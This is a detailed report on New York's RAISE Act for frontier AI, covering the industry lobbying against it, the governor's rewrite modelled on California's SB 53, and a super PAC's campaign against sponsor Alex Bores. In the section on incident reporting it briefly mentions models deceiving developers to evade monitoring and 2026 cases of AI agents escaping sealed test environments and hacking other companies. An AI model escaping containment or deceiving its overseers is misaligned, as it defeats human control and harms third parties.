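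We can't infer from the universities' silence whether they supported the campaign, and there is no evidence that they paid for it or approved it. The AI Alliance has more than 190 members and runs technical projects, such as a catalog of trustworthy datasets, that would give a university good reason to join. But a coalition that includes Yale and Cornell sounds more neutral than a technology trade association, which may have made the ads more persuasive to anyone who looked up who was behind them.

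The bill also posed little direct risk to universities because it exempted their academic research. The AI Alliance criticized this exemption on its campaign page, saying it ignored the possible dangers of models that academics produce. Its better argument on behalf of universities was that companies might move their research laboratories out of New York or stop working with academics there to avoid liability. That could have happened to some joint projects, but the AI Alliance did not name a company that planned to do either.

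### The last weeks before the signature

In the weeks before Hochul's December deadline, the American Innovators Network also sent New Yorkers text messages warning that the bill would destroy jobs, according to an early 2026 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. The group collected phone numbers through its campaign web pages, where people who wanted to contact the governor could agree to receive automated calls and texts. Gounardes recalled ads and texts claiming that the RAISE Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". He said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating the final changes with Hochul, as Andreessen Horowitz and industry groups took turns publishing attacks on the bill.

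He had earlier told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his children's online safety bill two years before. Bores compared the opponents to the tobacco and oil industries and accused them of trying to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". Both men had an interest in presenting the bill as under attack from a rich and powerful industry, particularly Bores, who was running for Congress by November.

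Documented spending against the bill totals about $325,000, with $300,000 from the American Innovators Network and up to $25,000 from the AI Alliance. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the American Innovators Network's spending after October and all spending by NetChoice, CCIA, Alphabet, Meta and other opponents. The San Francisco Public Press described a "multimillion-dollar" campaign across New York and California, which makes sense only if it includes other money, such as the funds of Leading the Future, which was planning election ads against Bores. The outlet also credited Leading the Future with the campaign to "champion responsible AI", a phrase Transformer had found in the American Innovators Network's contract with J Strategies. Leading the Future and the American Innovators Network are separate organizations, though Andreessen Horowitz backed both.

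Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 re-election campaign. The San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reported that she traveled to San Francisco to seek donations with help from Ron Conway, an investor and backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Supporters of the bill raised money for her too. On 3 October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant that drew AI experts and software engineers and brought in nearly $250,000, about as much as the lobbying contracts that Transformer found. Neither event is evidence that Hochul changed the bill, or agreed to sign it, in return for money.

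### The campaign for a signature

Supporters sent more letters than opponents, at least while the bill was in the legislature. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, of which 73 backed the bill. They came from AI safety groups, start-ups, venture capital firms and independent experts, among others. The count is a better measure of how well each side organized than of public opinion, and dozens of people or groups can sign a single letter.

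Labor groups also supported the bill, but parents became the most visible part of the campaign in its final weeks. In a letter on 17 November, The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation of large technology companies, joined a coalition in writing that the bill offered the kind of basic protection that governments had failed to provide when social media was new. More than 150 people signed the parents' letter of 12 December, which The Tech Oversight Project (2025) organized with another advocacy group, ParentsTogether. The signers accused some of the world's largest AI companies of "waging an aggressive lobbying campaign" against even basic safety requirements.

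## What did Governor Hochul change, and did industry get what it asked for?

The legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Hochul on 9 December 2025. The same day she sent the sponsors a redline, a copy of the bill marked with the changes she wanted. It replaced the whole text, almost word for word, with SB 53, California's new frontier AI law. Lapowsky broke the story in the Transformer article *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an …* after speaking to two people who had read the redline.

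Lapowsky quoted hostile comments. One source said SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" for AI regulation and would now "suddenly become the ceiling." Another comment was that signing such a bill would be little different from vetoing it. The largest developers already had to follow these rules in California, so copying them would mostly have let New York's attorney general punish the same violations.

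### Ten days of bargaining

Hochul at first treated the redline as her best offer, but legislators would not weaken the bill that much, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if they refused, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

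On 11 December, two days after the redline, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with that policy, including through a new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The order did not itself cancel any state law.

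Hochul and the sponsors reached a deal the following week, and she signed the bill on Friday 19 December. In her signing memorandum, she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. She also wrote that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications", though the changes amounted to a complete rewrite of the bill.

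Because Hochul signed the June text while agreeing to replace it, some early summaries mixed the two versions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) combined the June bill's $100 million threshold with the new law's lower fines, and listed a yearly outside audit that was in neither text.

### The four texts compared

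The table below compares the bill as passed, the redline, California's law and New York's final law. The redline column relies on accounts by Lapowsky, Axios and Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect.

| Provision | June 2025 text | Redline, 9 December | SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
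| Special rule for distilled models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duty to reduce risk | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Company follows its own plan | Company follows its own plan | Company follows its own plan |
| Detail in safety plans | Testing procedure "in detail" | General approach | General approach | "In detail", on ten subjects |
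| Deadline to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner if death is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Office that receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Not reported | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
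| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Companies with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, are exempt from the main duties but not all of them. Under the final law, bill S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. But the fines apply only to violations by a "large frontier developer", so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without facing these fines.

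The redline removed the June text's distillation clause, which was meant to reach companies like the Chinese developer DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said of the redline. The sponsors did not get the clause restored.

Dropping the duty to reduce risk matters as much as dropping the release ban. Under the June text, a state official could have argued that a company's safeguards were not good enough. Under the final law, a company decides for itself how much danger is too much and what to do about it, and the state can fine it for breaking its own plan. That gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer could still release a model after bad test results if its plan allowed this and it published a summary of the results.

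### A faster deadline for fewer incidents

The sponsors' clearest success was the 72-hour reporting deadline, but it applies to a much shorter list of events than it did in June. The June text covered the theft of a model's weights if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law covers theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model from a company's servers, the company would not have to tell New York unless the theft killed or injured someone. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model.

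Lapowsky wrote that the redline would require reports only after harm had occurred. This is nearly right, but SB 53 and the final law also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. New York requires a report of such deception even if no one was hurt, but only if it shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

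Events in 2026 show how much the definition matters. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) described several cases in which AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. If the law had been in force by then, a developer could have argued that nobody was injured, that the damage was far below $1 billion and that the agent had not deceived anyone. It would have been much harder to argue that these cases fell outside the June text's category for models acting on their own in ways no user had asked for.

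California's text also brought in some rules stricter than New York's. The final law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, while the June text required at least 100. It also covers harm from a model that evades its developer's control, even if the model's conduct would not be a crime. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. The June text required none of these summaries.

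### What the sponsors won back

On the day Hochul signed the bill, its sponsors published their own list of its improvements on California's law in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The list included the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, and the $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations. Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million.

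They also changed the wording on safety plans. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The change could matter because the attorney general can fine a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a page of generalities would now be a weak defense. But the law does not require a company to replace a poor safeguard that it has described in detail.

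The new office may be the most important gain. It can write regulations to implement the law, and is specifically allowed to consider requiring companies to report or publish more information. DWT pointed out that California's law does not give its Office of Emergency Services such broad power. New York could therefore demand more disclosure later without new legislation, although nothing in the text suggests that the office could restore the release ban by regulation.

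Large developers have to pay the office's costs, and the office sets each company's share. They also have to file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A company that does not file can be fined $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid fees. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest company required to file.

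Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". New York's law is stronger than California's on deadlines, fines and the power to make rules, but weaker on protection for employees. California forbids developers to retaliate against workers who report catastrophic risks and makes large developers provide an anonymous channel for such reports, while New York's law has no equivalent. According to MultiState, Bores's office said that state labor law already covered most, if not all, of what the bill's original employee protections would have.

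### Which changes had industry asked for?

Almost every cut in the redline addressed a complaint from someone in the industry. NetChoice had called "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" too vague to follow, and the redline removed the clauses that used them. Anthropic's Jack Clark had criticized the 72-hour deadline, the loose definition of a safety incident and the prospect of multimillion-dollar fines for minor violations. The redline changed all three. The AI Alliance had objected to the distillation clause, and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz preferred a threshold based on revenue.

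Hochul made a single decision, to use SB 53, and all of these changes followed from it. She did not grant industry's requests one at a time, so the matches are not independent of each other and are weaker evidence of influence than they appear.

Hochul's redline would have brought to New York several concessions from earlier bargaining over California's SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to that bill reduced its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, gave lighter duties to developers with less than $500 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. But industry did not draft SB 53, and its official supporters included Encode, which also defended the RAISE Act.

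The most important request is therefore the general one to bring the New York bill closer to SB 53. Axios reported that AI companies and start-ups had been making it before the redline. Dayen added that a Tech:NYC representative had recently told The New York Times that the group wanted the same thing. There is good evidence that industry asked for this change and that Hochul proposed it within weeks.

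Hochul may even have proposed more than Tech:NYC wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the association had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, and that the redline ignored those preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, Hochul seems to have decided to copy California and argue about the details later, rather than simply work from the association's list.

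Opponents also failed to get several things they wanted:

- NetChoice, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network had called for a veto.
- Clark had worried that companies would get no chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state acted. The final law does not guarantee one, though it excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.
- NetChoice had argued that making companies describe their risks was compelled speech. The final law makes them describe more.
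- No industry group is on record asking for a new regulator that could write rules and charge developers for its costs.

Developers of open models did better, since the release ban was why the AI Alliance had warned of a "de facto ban" on their models. Hochul's memorandum also said that developers could describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated party had modified. The bill that carried out the agreement has no such clause, although nothing in it would stop developers from describing those limits in a report.

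Opponents who wanted no law failed, but those who wanted California's law got most of it, including everything they had asked for on the release ban and the revenue threshold. Some changes in the last ten days then went against them. Large developers already had to comply with SB 53, so New York's law mainly adds a shorter deadline, more detailed plans, registration and fees.

### Other reasons for the rewrite

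Hochul publicly justified the changes on grounds of uniformity, saying the law built on California's framework to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". This is a reasonable goal, since two sets of definitions would add paperwork without necessarily adding safety. But lobbyists had also told New York that state bills should be uniform so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. We can't tell from Hochul's statement whether this argument persuaded her or gave her a respectable reason to do what a powerful industry wanted.

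Her objection about specificity explains only part of the redline. The June text left "unreasonable" and "appropriate" undefined, and the SB 53 language replaced them with a list of subjects that a plan must cover. But the redline also cut the fine from $10 million to $1 million and replaced a $100 million spending threshold with a $500 million revenue threshold, and the original figures were already specific.

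Trump's executive order cannot have caused the redline, because he signed the order two days later. The threat of it could have played a part, since he had said that week that he would sign one. A law that closely matched California's SB 53 would be harder to attack as part of a confusing patchwork, and some people had suggested SB 53 as a model for a national standard. But the bill got stronger after the order came out, possibly because a Democratic governor running for re-election would have found it awkward to veto an AI safety bill a week after Trump moved against such laws. This explanation is a guess based on the timing. Publicly, Hochul used the signing to contrast herself with a federal government that she said "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI."

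Governor Hochul often amends bills, so she would probably have requested some changes to the RAISE Act regardless of who lobbied her, but that habit does not explain why she crossed out every line.

One explanation is that Hochul feared the super PAC. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the same week as the redline, more than six months before the primary. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one of Lapowsky's sources said. That is weak evidence, since the source is unnamed and was guessing. Hochul also had other reasons to think about money, because both sides had held fundraisers for her. Dayen's sources suggested that she let the bill wait to raise as much as possible from each side. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions."

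The simplest explanation that fits the dates is that California gave Hochul a new option. In June, her main choices were to sign a strict bill, veto it, or negotiate every clause at length. After Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September, she could copy a law that another Democratic governor had accepted and that companies were asking for. Lobbying probably made that option more attractive, but the available evidence cannot show whether she would have chosen it without the pressure.

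### How companies and advocates received the law

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the result. According to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told The New York Times that the company still preferred a single federal standard but that having both New York and California on board was "a big step in the right direction". Anthropic told the newspaper that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy.

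Both companies' support is easy to understand because they already had to follow SB 53, and the final law required little that was new to them. It also placed similar duties on their large competitors.

Lobbying groups for technology companies were less conciliatory and were promising to put more pressure on lawmakers who regulated AI, according to Andrews. The article also quoted Leading the Future's complaint about "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws", but that complaint was about the June text. Leading the Future continued its campaign against Bores after the deal.

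The sponsors described the compromise as a victory. Bores said the negotiations had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", which answered the fear Lapowsky's source had expressed ten days earlier. He also said they had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, applauded both states but told Andrews that their laws should be "the starting point, not the finish line for legislation."

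Before the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and the new office, Dayen called the redline a major victory for AI interests and thought it might make Trump's efforts to block state laws unnecessary. That judgment still holds for the release ban, which neither of the country's two largest technology states now has.

### The law in December 2026

The legislature passed the amendments it had agreed to. Bores's version of the amending bill, A9449, appeared on 6 January 2026, and Gounardes introduced S8828 two days later. The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January, the same count as in June, and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

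That was slightly late. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, and Hochul had not yet signed the amending bill, which moved the date to 1 January 2027. On paper, New York therefore banned the release of unreasonably dangerous AI models for about eight days. This had little practical importance because both chambers had already voted to replace the ban.

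The Department of Financial Services, which already regulates cybersecurity at banks and insurers, calls its new office DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. On 21 September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. As deputy director, Gilman will oversee the law's introduction. Bores stood beside Hochul at the announcement, three months after he lost his primary. Spangler reported that Hochul said the state could also look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

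DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Cristy Phillips, who had worked on economic cases in James's office, will lead the unit, which was still hiring. In September James had also publicized an online portal where technology workers could report dangerous AI development, but it does not replace the job protections that the sponsors removed from the bill in June 2025.

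The main threat to the law comes from the federal government. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January, but early in 2026 ML Strategies, a government relations firm, saw no public sign that it had taken action against any state. In April DWT warned that the New York and California laws could be "prime targets". It noted that Trump had since asked, in a broader policy framework, for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

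A federal lawsuit could argue that the safety plans are compelled speech, or that New York is in effect regulating companies across the country. The second argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state laws that burden trade between states. MultiState thinks New York's law is somewhat better protected against this argument than California's SB 53, because it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The law's similarity to SB 53 may also help, since a company can meet most of both states' requirements with one set of documents.

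The White House had not softened its position by September. In response to Hochul's announcement, an official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States" should not dictate national AI policy. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions." In mid-November state officials were still preparing for the law to start on schedule.

If federal rules or guidance ever set reporting standards at least as strict as New York's, the law also allows DIGIT to let developers follow those standards instead and send the state copies of their reports.

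## Why did a super PAC choose Alex Bores as its first target?

On 17 November 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat. Governor Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act.

### The network and the two people who run it

Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, described it as a push against "tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them". In its own announcement, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to be the "political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, where legislators were writing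 AI bills, and to expand nationwide in 2026.

The super PAC's two leaders come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory and recently took a senior post at its parent company, Stagwell, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Josh Vlasto is a Democrat who worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and was chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He was also the spokesperson for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The industry spent more than $130 million through super PACs in the 2024 general elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent critic of crypto, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

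Leading the Future copied Fairshake's structure. Its main super PAC collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Voters in a Democratic primary therefore see the name of a committee that works only on Democratic races, although its money comes mostly from the same few donors as American Mission's. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors and can run ads about a candidate's record on AI as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote against".

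### Pledges and receipts

Reports of the network's funds vary widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Money that backers had committed by the launch in August 2025 |
| $125 million | The network's own total for the second half of 2025, including its nonprofits |
| $50.3 million | The main super PAC's receipts for 2025, as reported to the FEC |
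| $75.1 million | The main super PAC's reported receipts by late 2026 |

The FEC figures are the most reliable because filing false information can bring legal penalties. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions, $50 million of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each through their firm on 22 August. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. The other $100,000 came from Perplexity, an AI search company.

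Two more of the network's best-known backers gave to its affiliates. NOTUS reported that investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big and that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. OpenAI is not among the listed donors, but the Manhattan contest still became known as a fight between two AI companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) is one example of this description. Brockman's position at OpenAI explains it, but he and his wife gave their own money, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave twice as much as the couple over the whole election cycle.

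The $125 million figure is hard to reconcile with the filings. The network said it had $70 million left at the start of 2026, which implies it had spent $55 million in less than five months. But its super PACs had spent less than $2 million in that time. They held $49.6 million between them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Either the nonprofits had spent tens of millions of dollars or, more likely, the $125 million included pledges that donors had not yet paid. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, which brought the main super PAC to about $75 million.

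Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on FEC data, lists a total of $80.8 million for the whole network. That total appears to count $5 million twice, once when donors gave it to Leading the Future and again when Leading the Future transferred it to Think Big.

### The announcement and the $10 million pledge

Moffatt and Vlasto accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, a copy of CNBC's report from that day. They said bills like the RAISE Act would weaken American competitiveness and national security and leave users exposed to foreign manipulation. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* described the campaign against Bores as payback for his bill and reported that they also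 promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates" in other states.

The size of the spending pledge is less well documented. In *Alex Bores*, an essay published in The Nation a week before the primary, Bores (2026) wrote that a caller told him on 16 November that the super PAC would spend "millions" against him. He said the group raised this to "at least $10 million" three weeks later, around the time of its first ad. His campaign used the same figure, but Leading the Future is not known to have stated it publicly. TechCrunch wrote that Moffatt and Vlasto had told Politico about a "multibillion-dollar" effort, which is almost certainly a mistake for "multimillion-dollar".

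Ten million dollars would have been a fifth of what the main super PAC received in 2025. The network's transfers make the figure believable. Leading the Future gave Think Big $5 million on 15 December and another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Think Big also spent on other Democratic races, and eventually reported spending $8.2 million against Bores.

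### The group's case for one national law

Moffatt and Vlasto said the country needed "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". Like NetChoice, they objected to a "patchwork" of state laws, which they argued would slow American AI and help China overtake the United States. Vlasto told CNBC that settling the rules was urgent because it was "still the early innings of the technology" and people were adopting it quickly.

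At least in public, the group did not oppose all regulation. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats who had each said AI needed regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Vlasto said the candidates it supported would pass a "strong and smart" national framework.

Bores also preferred a federal law, so the disagreement was over what that law should contain and whether states could act before Congress did. NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress had twice declined to limit those laws in 2025. CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reported that, a week after the announcement about Bores, Build American AI began a campaign to persuade Congress to override the state laws. That campaign also had a $10 million budget, separate from the pledge against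 Bores.

The claim about China is the weakest part of the case. Most of the June 2025 text was about disclosure, which would have taken companies some staff time. Only the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models could have directly held back an American product. The ban could have mattered if New York had interpreted it broadly or many states had copied it, but one state's disclosure rules were unlikely to decide the competition between the United States and China.

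### Was the aim to "make an example" of Bores?

Bores thought the group wanted to frighten other politicians. According to his essay, its founders had openly said they wanted to "make an example" of him to discourage anyone else from regulating AI. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on a forum for effective altruists, quotes a nearly identical passage from his campaign. Neither text identifies who used the phrase, when or where, and no first-hand source for it has been found. The phrase may be a real remark or the campaign's summary of what the founders meant, so it is not reliable evidence that they admitted to this motive.

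There is better evidence that the group wanted to influence more than one election. Its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), commits it to opposing policies that "stifle innovation" and "those who support that agenda". In a single announcement, the group attacked Bores and threatened to oppose policymakers in other states. In *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (Politico Magazine, March 2026), Vlasto said the first ad was meant to present Bores as an "outlier" from a bipartisan group of reasonable people. Vlasto linked him to a "doomer" movement that fears AI could destroy humanity.

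Treating Bores as an outlier could also make an example of him. Other politicians may decide that his position is extreme, or that holding it is politically risky. Vlasto described only the first effect. Adam Billen of Encode, which had campaigned for the RAISE Act, described the second. "Leading the Future's goal is not actually to kill Alex's race," he told the magazine, adding that the group wanted to scare other legislators "into submission".

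Adam Kovacevich, who unlike Billen was not an opponent of the group, runs Chamber of Progress, one of the trade associations that had asked Hochul to veto the bill. He told Rogelberg that this kind of political spending is partly about helping friends and hurting opponents, and partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He took the signal to mean that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. That description doesn't fully fit Bores, who had sent drafts to AI companies and dropped the outside audits they rejected.

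Kovacevich also thought that Leading the Future would probably not have existed without Anthropic's support for state AI laws. If he is right, the network's founders were responding to a rival company's political strategy as well as to legislators such as Bores.

Fairshake set a precedent in 2024 when it ran ads that did not mention cryptocurrency against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. A person familiar with Fairshake said the ads were meant to do more than damage Porter, according to a New Yorker article that Coinlive republished. Vlasto's role in both groups makes a similar purpose more likely in Bores's case, but does not prove it.

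Leading the Future released its first ad against Bores at the same time as an ad supporting Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who promised to ensure "America's AI dominance". Vlasto said the super PAC wanted to provide a contrast with Bores's policy. Candidates could infer from the two ads that, depending on their position on AI, the super PAC might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars supporting them or millions attacking them.

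The donors probably wanted to keep Bores out of Congress as well as deter other politicians. He had already passed one AI law over the industry's objections and wanted to write more in Washington. But Molly White, a researcher who studies the technology industry's political spending, told Michigan Public that "one fairly junior congressperson" would probably not have much effect on federal AI rules. If she is right, keeping Bores out was a poor reason by itself to promise $10 million, and much of the value to the donors must have come from deterring others.

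### Why this race?

Jerry Nadler announced his retirement in September 2025, and Bores joined the race to succeed him in October. More than half a dozen other candidates eventually ran, including Lasher, who had worked for Nadler, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. The district, which covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, is so heavily Democratic that the June primary would in effect choose its next member of Congress.

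Many journalists and wealthy political donors live or work in Manhattan, so an attack on a candidate there was likely to get national coverage. That made the race a good place to send a message, either about the RAISE Act or about the risks of writing such a bill.

Bores was also likely to lose anyway. A lawyer at Encode quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said he was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. A person familiar with spending on AI politics described the opportunity to Politico Magazine: "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory." If all eight had equal chances, each would have a seven-in-eight chance of losing without any attack ads.

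By Citation Needed's count, the network spent money in 50 races, and practically all of its negative spending was against Bores. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, was also running for an open House seat, but he was a stronger candidate in a less crowded field. He already represented all of San Francisco in the state senate, while Bores represented only part of Manhattan in the Assembly. Bores was therefore a safer target for a group that wanted to win its first race.

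Leading the Future may also have timed the announcement to influence negotiations over the RAISE Act, which the legislature delivered to Hochul 22 days later. The group has not publicly said so, and Bores's entry into the race a few weeks earlier is enough to explain the timing. The group paid a polling firm $89,000 on 28 October, but its FEC report does not list the poll's subject.

### How Bores used the attack

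Bores later admitted that the announcement rattled him at first, but he responded the same day. He told CNBC that he had a master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly ten years of experience in technology. He said the group's backers were "telling on themselves" if they were scared of being regulated by people who understood their business.

He repeated the line on X, linked to his campaign's donation page and asked for money from anyone who did not want "Trump megadonors writing all tech policy", Common Dreams reported. The description suited a Democratic primary but left out Vlasto's career in Democratic politics. NBC News had reported in October that the Trump administration was annoyed with Leading the Future for working with Democratic operatives.

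The same day, Bores told a workshop on AI and journalism in Washington that he appreciated how open the group was about its reasons. "I just basically forward that to my constituents," he said. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) helped him by calling the attacks a "badge of honor". The super PAC's spending had brought national attention to Bores, a state legislator in a crowded primary.

In the last three months of 2025, Bores raised about $420,000 from donors connected to AI safety groups and another $364,000 from employees of major AI companies, according to Politico Magazine. That period includes his campaign launch and several weeks before the super PAC's announcement, so the attack cannot account for all of the money. Vlasto could also use the donations to support the claim that Bores belonged to a "doomer" network.

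Nu Wexler, a communications consultant who has worked for Google, Facebook and Twitter, agreed that being named as a target had elevated Bores "above the field". But he told the magazine that the attention would do Bores more harm than good if the group then spent $2 million on ads against him and he lost.

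## What did the advertisements against Bores say?

Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that spends on Democratic races, began its advertising against Bores with a complaint about AI law. The later ads that journalists described were mostly about Bores himself: his years at Palantir, his link to the convicted cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, and the funding of his congressional campaign.

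| First reported | Medium | Reported cost | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Video | Nearly $120,000 | State laws like the RAISE Act would crush innovation |
| January 2026 | Television and digital | $326,000 at first | Bores made money from technology for deportations |
| March 2026 | Mail | No separate figure | Bankman-Fried's associates were paying for Bores's campaign |
| June 2026 | Television | No separate figure | Corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores |

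The first two costs come from City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The others are hard to work out because Think Big's reports to the FEC give only broad purposes, such as "digital advertising", and almost always list the same payee. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC about this in May 2026. According to its *Complaint* (2026), 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, a company formed on 30 October 2025 with a Nevada mail center as its address. The group accused Think Big of using the company to hide which firms made and placed its ads. The allegation concerns disclosure, not whether the ads were true.

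### The ad about the RAISE Act

The December ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio. The ad came out in the same week as Hochul's redline, when the complaint about a patchwork had some basis. New York removed most of that basis within two weeks by settling on a law close to California's. The prediction about innovation was weaker from the start, since the bill covered only a handful of the largest developers and mostly required disclosure.

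Bores told the neighborhood news site West Side Rag that the early ads "were really targeted at Gov. Kathy Hochul" to stop her from signing the bill, and that Leading the Future decided to make an example of him only after she signed (Saltonstall, 2026, *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS*). His first claim fits the ad's subject and timing, but the second doesn't fit the dates, because the group had announced in November, a month before she signed, that it would try to defeat him.

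### The ad about Palantir

The second ad appeared in late January and linked Bores to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a Palantir customer and the federal agency that carries out deportations. The narrator said Bores had earned hundreds of thousands of dollars by "building and selling the tech for ICE" and had helped to power the agency's deportations, as quoted in The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* The ad also showed Bores's LinkedIn page and said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", according to Wright's February CNN report, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations for the*.

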